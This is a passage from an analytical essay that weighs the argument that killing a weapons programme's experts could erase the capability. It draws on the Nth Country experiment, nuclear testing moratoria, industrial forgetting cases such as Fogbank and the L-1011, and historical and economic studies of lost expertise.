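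The physicists believed they had produced a credible design. It is less certain that the bomb would have worked, because government censors removed nearly all the technical conclusions from the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no sign in the remaining text that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to perform as planned. Two Livermore reviewers wrote that their more detailed calculations disagreed with some of the team's figures, and that confidence in the predicted size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. When Wellerstein wrote, the main favourable assessment available was a recollection, decades after the experiment, that a senior designer had told the team their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

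Records that the Archive has since released strengthen the case for success. The same senior designer described the experiment as a success when introducing the team's classified briefings in 1967 and 1968, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Both statements were made at the time, so they do not rely on later recollection. However, neither is independent of Livermore or addresses the reviewers' specific doubts. The design would probably have produced some kind of nuclear explosion, but it is unclear how large.

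Even if the team had succeeded completely, it would not have reproduced the capability that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. The team assumed that its imaginary country already had a reactor, explosives plants, workshops and several hundred employees. Nobody cast, machined or assembled anything for the finished design, and those steps caused most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes. The three physicists could also use Livermore's computers, and they ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the laboratory answered that they probably could not.

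Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material and not know-how, which is fair for designing a weapon on paper but goes too far for making one. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about erasure. If every designer in a country died, capable physicists from outside the field could probably recover the basic ideas from a library within a few years, but they would then face the practical work that Khariton's engineers faced.

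### Three concessions

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate the effects of losing tacit knowledge. One is that everybody now knows a bomb can be built. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that it was feasible enough to justify the cost. Hiroshima removed the Soviet doubts, Britain's test in 1952 encouraged France, and China's in 1964 showed poorer countries that they might manage it too. One of the Nth Country physicists called this knowledge the team's big advantage over the wartime pioneers. Governments can also learn from earlier programmes which approaches are worth funding. The early Soviet programme could concentrate on plutonium because the Americans had made it work. Killing experts cannot remove this knowledge, and Collins's physicists in Glasgow showed how much it matters when an experiment keeps failing.

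Relevant skills also exist outside weapons laboratories. People who run civilian reactors learn to handle nuclear materials and predict how they behave, and specialists in conventional explosives have some of the other skills. South Africa's foreign partners in nuclear power made its engineers more competent, though they did not directly help its weapons programme. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the erasure argument, because a country with a nuclear power industry has partly trained replacements who have never worked on a weapon.

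The third concession is that all the well-documented programmes may have been more elaborate than necessary. Most governments wanted a first bomb that would lead to a larger and better arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a government wanting only a crude device would need less skill. They add in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts.

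After these concessions, the paper no longer treats lost skill as enough for lasting disarmament. It compares tacit knowledge to friction, because having to relearn it would slow rearmament and give inspectors more time to notice. Disarmament would last only if fissile material were also controlled and governments no longer wanted the weapons.

### What happened when testing stopped

A partial trial of the theory has been under way since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive testing. An earlier voluntary moratorium began in 1958 and lasted three years. Former staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people at the laboratories came to trust their computer programs more during those years, especially as some senior staff left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had unknowingly lost some of their understanding and had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain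 weapons.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how, after testing ended in the 1990s, the US government funded Stockpile Stewardship, a large programme of simulation and laboratory experiments intended partly to preserve expertise. Ritchie reports that Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and the sociologist Christopher Henke, who studied the programme in 2012, called it "sociotechnical repair". The laboratories rebuilt equipment, reorganised the way they produced knowledge around modelling and simulation, and adopted stewardship as their new purpose. Sims and Henke argue that institutions have to keep repairing and revising such knowledge, which is never a fixed stock.

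This amounts to a reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi from inside one of the laboratories they studied. They had pictured judgement being lost as people with testing experience retired. On Sims and Henke's account, judgement changed instead, because people kept working with the weapons in a different way. This is some evidence against the idea that expertise disappears when one practice ends. It does not show that the new knowledge is as good as the old, and the episode of 1958 calls for caution because the laboratories were confident then too.

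The skill of carrying out a nuclear test fared worse. A 1993 presidential directive required the Energy Department to be able to conduct one within two to three years of an order. Staff at the Nevada test site held exercises and kept a list of retired colleagues they could call back. Even so, a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired associate director of Los Alamos quoted in the report thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

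The United States had lost much of this skill even though nobody had attacked its experts, its documents were intact and it was under orders to stay ready. That is good evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's central claim that skills are lost without practice. But the country does not seem to have been left to start from nothing. In 2017, after a quarter of a century without practice, the Energy Department estimated that it would need six to ten months for a simple test with some rules waived, and five years for a test to develop a new capability. These figures may be optimistic, because the department had an interest in appearing ready.

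Nuclear tests are hard to resume partly because they combine so many kinds of work. Geoffrey Steeves, an American air force officer whom Ritchie cites, counted fifteen specialties, from nuclear chemistry to drilling. This partly supports the argument that killing experts can erase a capability, because losing any one specialty can hold up an organisation that needs all fifteen. But no small group of people knows all of them, and some, such as drilling, have plenty of practitioners in other industries.

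### How a weapons programme comes apart

Ritchie uses these episodes to ask what would make disarmament hard to reverse. He treats a weapons programme as a system with four elements: materials, including factories and equipment; competencies, or what people can do; institutions; and the shared meanings that make the work seem worthwhile. In weak decline, production stops but the elements survive, so a government can reassemble them fairly easily. In strong decline, the elements themselves are lost. The equipment and the skilled people are gone, and the law may forbid the work.

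All four elements weakened in the United States after the Cold War. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, careers in the field became less attractive, the laboratories struggled to recruit, and safety and environmental problems closed important plants. Relocating the lost production would have taken at least 12 years, by one estimate. Congress was alarmed and ordered a series of studies, and the government spent heavily to reverse the decline. Ritchie concludes from this that a weapons programme survives only as long as people work to maintain it.

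He doubts that any process could make disarmament permanent, because a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, would probably manage it. He therefore prefers to describe disarmament as a spectrum. At one end, a country has dismantled its warheads but kept the components and everything else. At the other, it has given up the means of production, and possibly nuclear power as well.

An attack on experts affects only part of this list. It damages competencies directly, and fear may weaken institutions by driving away recruits, but the factories and equipment remain intact. The attack may also strengthen the belief that the country needs the weapon, whereas in the American case the fading of that belief did much to start the decline.

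### Abandoned without being forgotten

Ward Hayes Wilson, whose book *It Is Possible* is reviewed in *Who, exactly, will ban the bomb?* (2024), thinks the debate about uninvention starts from a wrong premise. His argument, set out in an essay in Common Dreams, is that nobody ever disinvents a technology. People give it up when it stops being useful, even if the knowledge of how to make it survives. Stone axes did not disappear because people forgot how to make them. The Stanley company sold more than 10,000 steam cars between 1897 and 1927, but steam cars are now museum pieces. Armies dropped the hand mortar, a gun of the 1600s that fired a lit grenade, because it was so likely to kill its user, although rulers could have gone on ordering it. A sharper version of the argument appears in Inkstick, where saying that we are stuck with the bomb because we can't disinvent it is likened to saying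 that a man will live for ever because he can't be "reverse-born".

The history is sound, and it corrects the mistaken belief that people who know how to make something must make it. But the essay offers little argument for its claim that nuclear weapons are not very useful either, and governments that keep them plainly disagree. Abandoning a technology also differs from losing the ability to make it, since a competent workshop could build a hand mortar today.

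Wilson's point and MacKenzie and Spinardi's are more compatible than they first appear. People stop making a thing because they no longer want it, and after a few decades without practice the skill fades. Someone who kills experts to end a programme is trying to cause that loss of skill while the government still wants the weapon.

### What a killing would leave in place

Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in their newspaper article that tacit knowledge dies with the people who have it if those people die "without a new generation of nuclear-weapons designers to pass it on to". The lack of a new generation is essential to this claim, and it is one of three conditions that an attack on a working programme would not meet. The claim is therefore different from the erasure argument, although a reader could confuse the two.

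Uninventing nuclear weapons would require a long halt in designing and producing them. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined a halt of about two generations, long enough for nearly everyone with experience to retire or die. If experts were killed, the survivors would have been at work as recently as the week before. They would remember which supplier was reliable and what went wrong the last time, and their equipment would still be set up. Even years after the last American nuclear test, officials could still draw up a list of retired testers.

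It also requires that there be no successors, but a working programme has people at every stage of training. On the designers' own figures, someone four years into the job would be about a year from being useful, although that last year would be harder without a teacher. Britain's Los Alamos veterans knew some parts of the work well and others hardly at all, and a programme that had kept its juniors in narrow jobs for secrecy could have the same gaps. It would still have the production staff, who in every well-documented case solved much of the practical problem.

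Finally, the capability can be lost only if nobody else is doing the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a world in which all the nuclear powers had stopped. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and many more have nuclear industries whose workers have some of the same skills. A government that lost its experts could look for help abroad, as Pakistan is said to have done, or reassign people from its nuclear power stations.

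An attacker could try to create the missing conditions by striking again each time the work resumed and threatening anyone who took it up. But to uninvent the weapon, it would have to continue for decades against a government that still wanted one.

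## How industries forget skills and relearn them

Industries lose skills without anybody being killed. Orders fall, a production line slows or closes, and the workers retire or find other jobs. Years later, somebody wants the product again. These episodes bear on the third premise of the erasure argument, that survivors cannot rebuild lost knowledge from documents, machines and products soon enough to matter. Economists call this loss of skills organisational forgetting, and they disagree about how fast it happens.

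### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build a plane fell as a factory built more of them. Economists write the pattern as

c = c₁ × n^(−b)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit, c is the cost of the nth, and b measures how fast the factory learns. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Wright's estimates led engineers to expect a fall of about 20 per cent per doubling, which corresponds to a b of 0.32. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000.

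On this formula a factory can never get worse, and a plane built ten years ago teaches as much as one built last month. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple replaced total output with a stock of experience that wears away:

experience this month = r × experience last month + last month's output

The retention rate r is the share of experience that remains from one month to the next. If r is 1, nothing is forgotten and the formula reduces to the old one.

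Suppose production stops for a year. If a factory retains 96 per cent of its experience each month, 0.96¹², or about 61 per cent, is left at the end of the year. If it retains 75 per cent each month, only about 3 per cent is left. The effect on labour also depends on b. If b is 0.63, as estimated for one airliner, the first plane after the stoppage takes about 36 per cent more labour than the last one before it at the higher retention rate, and nearly nine times as much at the lower rate.

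### Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple studied the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships the United States built in the Second World War. According to Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1999), sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years. This was by far the largest production run of any single class of ship, so researchers could compare many yards doing nearly the same work.

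The economist César Hidalgo, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, says the three researchers estimated a loss of 15 to 25 per cent of knowledge a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep between 3 and 14 per cent of what it had learned.

This result has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building. The new estimates of the forgetting rate were much lower, and the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave between 69 and 48 per cent of the knowledge after a year.

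A shipyard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours to build it. If the model doesn't account for the type of ship, the extra hours look like lost skill.

### The L-1011

The best-known evidence for forgetting in peacetime comes from the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained Lockheed's records of direct labour hours for 238 of the 250 aircraft. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year with the fortunes of the airlines, whereas military planes are usually built at a steady rate.

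For the first 112 planes, the hours needed per plane followed a normal learning curve, falling by about 30 per cent each time total output doubled. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, finished in March 1980. A formula without forgetting cannot produce that rise. When Benkard added forgetting to the model, the unexplained variation fell by roughly four-fifths.

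An estimated 95 to 96 per cent of experience was retained from one month to the next. Benkard thought even this loss surprisingly fast, and attributed part of it to the union contract, which let senior workers claim better jobs when they opened up and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Much of the lost experience may therefore have belonged to people who had changed jobs within the company.

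Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978. Only about 70 per cent of the experience with older models carried over to the new one, even though Lockheed built both on the same line in the same plants. As a result, the first plane of the new type took about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old type would have. Survivors of an attack might have to depend on replacements from a neighbouring field, who would presumably bring less relevant experience than Lockheed's own workers did.

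Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think that Benkard's model left out simpler causes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and knew what tended to go wrong on an assembly line. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes how they added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to a model of the MD-80. When aircraft are grounded, an airline may demand spare parts that the factory has to take from unfinished planes. Their model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without organisational forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role, although they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

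They also found that costs rose slightly around strikes at both companies and soon returned to normal. They attribute this to supervisors and managers, who kept working on the line while the ordinary workers were away, so the organisation retained its knowledge. An attack on experts would instead remove senior people and leave the workforce, so the strikes provide little evidence about how well a factory would cope with one.

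### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers don't observe experience directly, so they infer forgetting when labor hours rise more than output can explain. Anything else that raises the hours, such as a missing part or a new model, will look like forgetting unless they measure it separately.

Forgetting is also hard to measure when production is steady. Benkard points out that a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting can fit the same data as a 25 per cent rate with 5 per cent forgetting. Only large swings in output separate the two, and such swings tend to come with layoffs, rushed hiring and supply problems.

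Some of the difference is probably real, because work that depends on individual skill should suffer more when people leave. David and Brachet (2011) could test this in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* because they knew which paramedic had attended each patient in ambulance calls for injuries in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They found that staff turnover accounted for about twice as much forgetting as the fading of skills among paramedics who stayed. They add that poor records can make both worse, since existing staff cannot refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to consult.

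Killing experts is a very sudden form of turnover, so these findings give some support to the idea that it would hurt. But Lockheed and the ambulance companies kept working, and their output only became slower or more expensive, which is degradation rather than erasure. The L-1011 line never closed during the period Benkard studied, so even the figure of 61 per cent after a year without production extends the formula beyond its evidence. The formula also assumes that experience comes only from making things. It leaves out the drawings, surviving machines and telephone calls to retired staff that people turn to when production has stopped.

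### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s and then stopped. By 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The old production facility was gone too. In 2000 the NNSA listed Fogbank among the refurbishment programme's highest risks and planned to build a new facility early, so that its staff would have time to relearn the work. It also considered a cheaper substitute that was easier to make, but it was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so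 before. Computer models could not show conclusively that the substitute would behave the same way, and nobody could try it in an explosion because nuclear testing had been halted.

The new facility opened about a year late, and the Fogbank it made was not good enough. According to a 2009 article in *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, a Los Alamos magazine, the engineers had tried to reproduce the old plant from its records, but some of the records were vague, and some of the new equipment was equivalent to the old but not identical. With the deadline close, the staff changed several parts of the process at once. In 2008 they had acceptable Fogbank but did not know which change had worked.

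They found the cause only afterwards. One of the raw materials had once contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and the modern cleaning process removed it. The original makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they never wrote this down or taught it to anyone. This is close to a pure case of what Collins called unrecognized knowledge.

The records outlined a process for the engineers, but it did not work. The old warheads still contained original Fogbank, which set a standard for the new batches, but a finished sample does not show how it was made. Retired staff were of limited use because they could have described every step correctly without mentioning the impurity. Keeping all of them on the payroll would therefore not have guaranteed success once the supply of raw material changed.

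The auditors estimated that the Fogbank problems cost $69 million and caused a delay of a year or more. The NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008. The recovery took about eight years from the plans of 2000, but designing and building a plant took up much of that time. The engineers ended up understanding the material better than the people who had first made it.

This case is the best example of lost knowledge in a weapons programme, but a poor example of erasure, because the agency eventually made the material again. It did so after losing the people, the plant and most of the written detail, a wider loss than killing experts alone would cause. But it was not under attack, had a large budget and could wait another year. A programme facing a war might have been unable to do the same.

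### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The engine last flew in 1973. According to a persistent rumour, NASA threw away its plans and so could not build another.

Years ago, Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General rebutted the rumour that the Saturn V blueprints had been lost. They survive on microfilm, and a federal archive in Georgia holds some 2,900 cubic feet of documents on the rocket. Rocketdyne, which made the engines, also began a "knowledge retention" programme in the late 1960s to record every aspect of their production in case somebody wanted to restart it, and filled dozens of volumes. Shawcross thought the main obstacle to rebuilding the rocket was finding suppliers who could still provide parts of 1960s design. If engineers had to redesign it around parts they could buy, they might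 as well, in his view, start with a new rocket.

Around 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama tried a more modest recovery. NASA was considering more powerful boosters for its next large rocket, and most of the engineers were too young to have seen an F-1 fire. According to Lee Hutchinson's 2013 account in *Ars Technica*, they took apart a stored engine and scanned the parts to make three-dimensional computer models. They then refurbished another surviving engine's gas generator, a small combustion chamber whose exhaust drives the turbine that pumps fuel and oxygen into the main engine. They fired the generator on a test stand in January 2013.

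The team needed the hardware because the drawings were incomplete in ways the people who drew them might not have noticed. Workers had built each engine largely by hand and had not always recorded how they dealt with small problems, so two engines made from the same drawings could differ. By measuring a real engine, the team could see what the welders and machinists had actually produced. The retired staff had made their main contribution decades earlier, when Rocketdyne collected what they knew while they still worked there.

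The test showed that engineers with no experience of the F-1 could understand its parts and run one of them, the generator. But that generator was an original, and nobody had to make a new engine. Companies proposed a simplified version, the F-1B, that would have replaced much of the old handwork with modern manufacturing, but NASA kept solid-fuel boosters and never ordered it. There is therefore no figure for how long a full recovery would have taken or what it would have cost.

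The F-1B proposal suggests that NASA didn't need to recover the old craft completely. NASA wanted a very powerful engine, and new machines could do some of what the welders had done by hand.

### Building reactors in Britain again

Britain finished a nuclear power station, Sizewell B, in 1995 and then built no more for over twenty years. It is now trying to start again at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where the French state company EDF is building two reactors of a type already running in China and Finland.

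The restart has been slow. When the government approved the project in 2016, EDF expected the first reactor to run in 2025 and the project to cost £18 billion in 2015 prices. In January 2024 the company estimated that the first reactor would start between 2029 and 2031 and that the project would cost £31 billion to £35 billion in the same prices. Lost skills explain only part of the delay and added cost. EDF says British regulation required some 7,000 design changes, which increased the amount of concrete by a quarter and steel by a third. The pandemic also disrupted the work.

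The learning is easier to see in the second reactor, which has the same design and site as the first and many of the same workers. EDF has reported that work on it is going 20 to 30 per cent faster. That is close to what an ordinary learning curve would predict for a second unit, though EDF has an interest in reporting gains because it has more reactors to sell. In July 2025 the government approved Sizewell C, a near copy of Hinkley, partly so that the industry would not have to relearn everything again.

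Britain could draw on people who had kept practising elsewhere, so it had more help than a state under sanctions would have. French engineers had designed the reactor, and operators abroad had already run it. Even so, relearning to build at this scale has taken most of a decade.

### When a lapse becomes permanent

The recoveries suggest that relearning depends most on being able to tell when an attempt has succeeded. The Fogbank team could change several things blindly because it had a standard to test each batch against. Without one, it might have kept producing bad material and believing it was good. Surviving products help for the same reason, even if they reveal little about how they were made. Records save time by ruling out most of the wrong approaches, but at Y-12 and Marshall they left gaps that engineers could fill only by working with real material.

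Relearning a skill also requires someone willing to pay for failed attempts. The United States needed Fogbank, so it spent what was necessary to make it again. It had no such need for the F-1 engine, and nobody has built a complete one since, although the evidence gives little reason to think it impossible. An outsider cannot tell a skill that nobody has tried to recover from one that nobody can recover. Most old industrial crafts are probably skills that nobody has tried to recover.

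A few losses seem to be real. The Byzantine Empire's incendiary weapon, Greek fire, depended on a closely guarded secret. Historians still disagree about exactly what it was, and no sample survives to test against. Armies later found other ways to set ships alight, so losing the recipe did not remove that ability for long.

These cases cannot show how often relearning succeeds, because failures leave fewer records than successes. A recovery produces test reports, audits and articles in company magazines. A failed attempt may end quietly in a cancelled budget or a substitute, and a skill that disappeared before anyone described it leaves no record. This makes relearning look easier than it is. But easy recoveries also get little attention, which makes relearning look harder. Fogbank became famous for being so difficult, while historians seldom write about a factory that reopens a line after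 five years and has it running within months.

Y-12 faced a harder task in one respect than a program recovering from an attack would. It had to relearn its process after roughly two decades, with the old facility gone, whereas an attack would interrupt work still under way. In another respect its task was easier, because retirement removes people gradually and gives them time to train successors. A killing gives no notice, and it may frighten off people who would otherwise have come back to help.

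## What happens to a field when its experts die or are driven out

The erasure argument assumes that an attacker can remove nearly everyone who has a skill and that nobody else can take their place. Epidemics, political purges and accidents have tested both assumptions. The clearest case of a group losing its skills comes from north-west Greenland.

### How the Inughuit lost the kayak

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, lived far from other Inuit groups. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people, who knew the most. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, including the tools that the dead had known how to make.

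Two explorers, Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, wintered with the Inughuit in 1853 and 1861. They found no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Without these tools the Inughuit could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the plentiful fish in the local streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance passages that keep heat in. The Inughuit remembered the missing tools but did not know how to make them.

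Remembering the Inuit bow was not enough to make one. Arctic driftwood is mostly spruce, which is too weak for a simple long bow, so Inuit bowyers made a short bow that was wide near the centre and thin from front to back. They curved it backward and lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the strain. Someone who had only seen a bow used would not know which of these details kept it from snapping, and the Inughuit had no old bow to examine.

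The Inughuit got the tools back in about 1862, when a party of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island. Its leader, Qillarsuaq, had begun his travels after a killing in the early 1840s and fled north after committing a second, according to *Living in an oasis*. The Inughuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. This makes it unlikely that they had given up the tools because they no longer needed them. Around 1900 their kayaks still resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island, not the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they had learned the design from the migrants rather than reinventing it.

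The Inughuit therefore went without these skills for about 40 years, until migrants arrived who could teach them. Nothing suggests that they were close to reinventing the kayak by then, so the loss might have lasted much longer if the migrants had not come.

Two European expeditions to the Canadian Arctic show how much a teacher can matter. Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped near King William Island in 1846 with a hand-picked crew and an extensive library. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for centuries, but Franklin's men did not learn their way of life, and the whole crew died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and brought his crew through safely. Boyd and colleagues use the contrast to argue that intelligence alone cannot replace knowledge that a people has built up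 over generations. The contrast also suggests that a willing teacher can pass on much of that knowledge in a couple of years.

### Tasmania and the number of learners

The Tasmanian case is slower and much more disputed. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich argues that Tasmanians then gradually lost their more difficult skills because too few people remained to learn from one another.

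When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in deposits from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen in deposits from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

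Henrich explains this with a simple model. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

A larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner for the next generation to copy. Skill improves only if the group is larger than

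N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a hard skill with α eight times as large as β, N* is about 1,670. A group of 4,000 learners would get better at it over the generations, and a group of 1,000 would get worse. For an easier skill with α five times β, N* is about 83, so both groups would improve. Henrich thinks this is why stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared in Tasmania, where he estimates there were roughly 800 active learners of any one skill.

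In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and the historical account. They say bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If a shortage of good learners had been the problem, those skills should have been lost first.

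They also doubt that people learn in the way the model requires. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and simulations of learning only from parents show no link between population size and skill. A group that has lost its best practitioners might also practise more. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for the complexity of a people's tools. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six found no such effect.

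Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the negative studies had counted the wrong people. The theory concerns everyone who shares information, and for a small band in regular contact with its neighbours, that group is much larger than the band itself. They also pointed out that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the threshold N* stays the same. Several laboratory experiments have found that larger or better-connected groups accumulate more skill at unfamiliar tasks.

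The reply left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so it did not address the argument about bone points and canoes. The critics have the better case on Tasmania. Experiments give some support to the broader idea that a skill is safer when more people share it, and that idea does not depend on the Tasmanian evidence.

Even if Henrich's model is entirely right, it gives little support to the idea that killing experts quickly erases a capability. Halving the number of learners lowers the change in skill by about 0.7β per generation, so a difficult skill fades over many generations, and only if the group stays small. The bone tools took thousands of years to disappear, whereas a government that loses half its experts can start training others the following month.

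The Inughuit and the Tasmanians were small populations with no written records and little or no contact with people who had the missing skills. The Inughuit also lost the tools. Such a group depends entirely on its living members to preserve a skill, and an epidemic can kill enough of them to end it. Few modern programmes are this vulnerable, although a secret one under sanctions may be small and isolated. It would still have documents and equipment, unless its attackers destroyed those as well.

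### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and others it considered politically unreliable, from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many buildings at the same universities. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and bomb damage also varied widely. Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) used these differences to compare the effects of losing people with the effects of losing buildings and equipment.

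When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower. Losing 10 per cent of its physical facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would drop to about the 42nd percentile after the loss of scientists and to about the 48th after the loss of facilities.

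*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reports that departments which lost more Jewish scientists did not recover for at least half a century. It cites earlier work by Waldinger, which found that doctoral students had worse careers if their departments had lost leading mathematicians. Such a department loses the work of the people dismissed and some of the work their students would have done.

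This is evidence that scientists are hard to replace, which supports the erasure argument's fourth premise. But Waldinger measured how much research a department produced, and a department can fall behind its rivals for fifty years and still be able to do physics. The persecution badly damaged German physics, but German physicists were still making major discoveries. In December 1938, more than five years after the dismissals began, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the chemical evidence for nuclear fission. They relied on their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden that summer, to help explain it.

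Meitner's part in the discovery also shows how dismissal differs from death. An exile can still answer letters and teach the same skills in another country. A government that tries to stop a rival's programme by driving its scientists abroad removes them from that programme but may hand their knowledge to a third country.

Losing a building may matter more than Waldinger's figures suggest when it holds unusual equipment. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) summarises a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and the fall persisted. An instrument that a laboratory has spent years building and adjusting is harder to replace than a bombed lecture hall.

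The war in Ukraine has deprived universities of people and damaged their buildings. Ganguli and Waldinger found that the country's 100 leading universities published 8,709 papers in 2021 and 7,857 in 2022, a fall of about 10 per cent. Bombing or shelling had damaged 22 of the universities. They think the loss of people explains more of the fall than the damage to buildings. However, their publication database was still adding papers from 2022 when they collected the data, and papers often appear long after the research.

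Nobody knows exactly how many scientists Ukraine has lost. The education ministry estimated that about 6,000 of 60,000 researchers had left. A survey in early 2023 put the share at 19 per cent, but the scientists who answered may not have been typical. Ganguli and Waldinger followed 535 of the most productive scientists and found that 5.4 per cent had published from a foreign address, a measure that would miss anyone who had moved but not yet published. Although perhaps one researcher in ten had left, Ukraine still produced about 90 per cent as many papers in the first year of the invasion as before.

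### When a leading scientist dies suddenly

Sudden deaths in peacetime make it easier to isolate the effect of losing one scientist, because political purges and wars also disrupt everything around the scientists they remove. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. They identified 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded 136 because colleagues could have anticipated the death or because the cause of death did not fit the study, leaving 112.

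One study examined the effect of eminent scientists' deaths on their co-authors, an average of 47 per scientist, on the faculties of American medical schools. It compared the co-authors' output before and after the death with that of similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

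The loss was larger for co-authors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's. It was no larger when the scientist had good connections to the main funding agency, which suggests that co-authors had lost a source of ideas more than a patron. Recent collaborators suffered only slightly more than others, so the main problem was probably not a gap in a working team. MIT News reports that the decline did not appear until several years after the death.

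A fall of 5 to 8 per cent in publishing across 47 co-authors is a serious loss to a field, equivalent to losing two to four average co-authors as well as the star. But the co-authors still published, on average, at more than nine-tenths of the expected rate without the person the study describes as irreplaceable. The study also left out graduate students and postdoctoral researchers unless they later joined a medical faculty, so it provides little evidence about the people who depend most on an expert's teaching.

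*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), by the economists Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, linked American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to compare the co-inventors of people who died early with the co-inventors of similar people who did not. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4 per cent less and had about 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by how often others cited them. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. Two people who have worked together for years know how to divide a problem between them, and a replacement with the same qualifications has to build that understanding from the beginning.

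Both studies measure new work through papers, patents and the money they bring in. A team can produce fewer new ideas and still keep its technical capability. For example, a factory that has lost its most inventive engineer may still make last year's product well.

The measures can also miss real losses. If the only person in a laboratory who could carry out a difficult procedure dies, the others may turn to a different subject and publish as much as before, even though the laboratory can no longer carry out the procedure. An average across thousands of collaborators could hide a few such cases, and these cases matter most to the question of whether killing experts can erase a capability.

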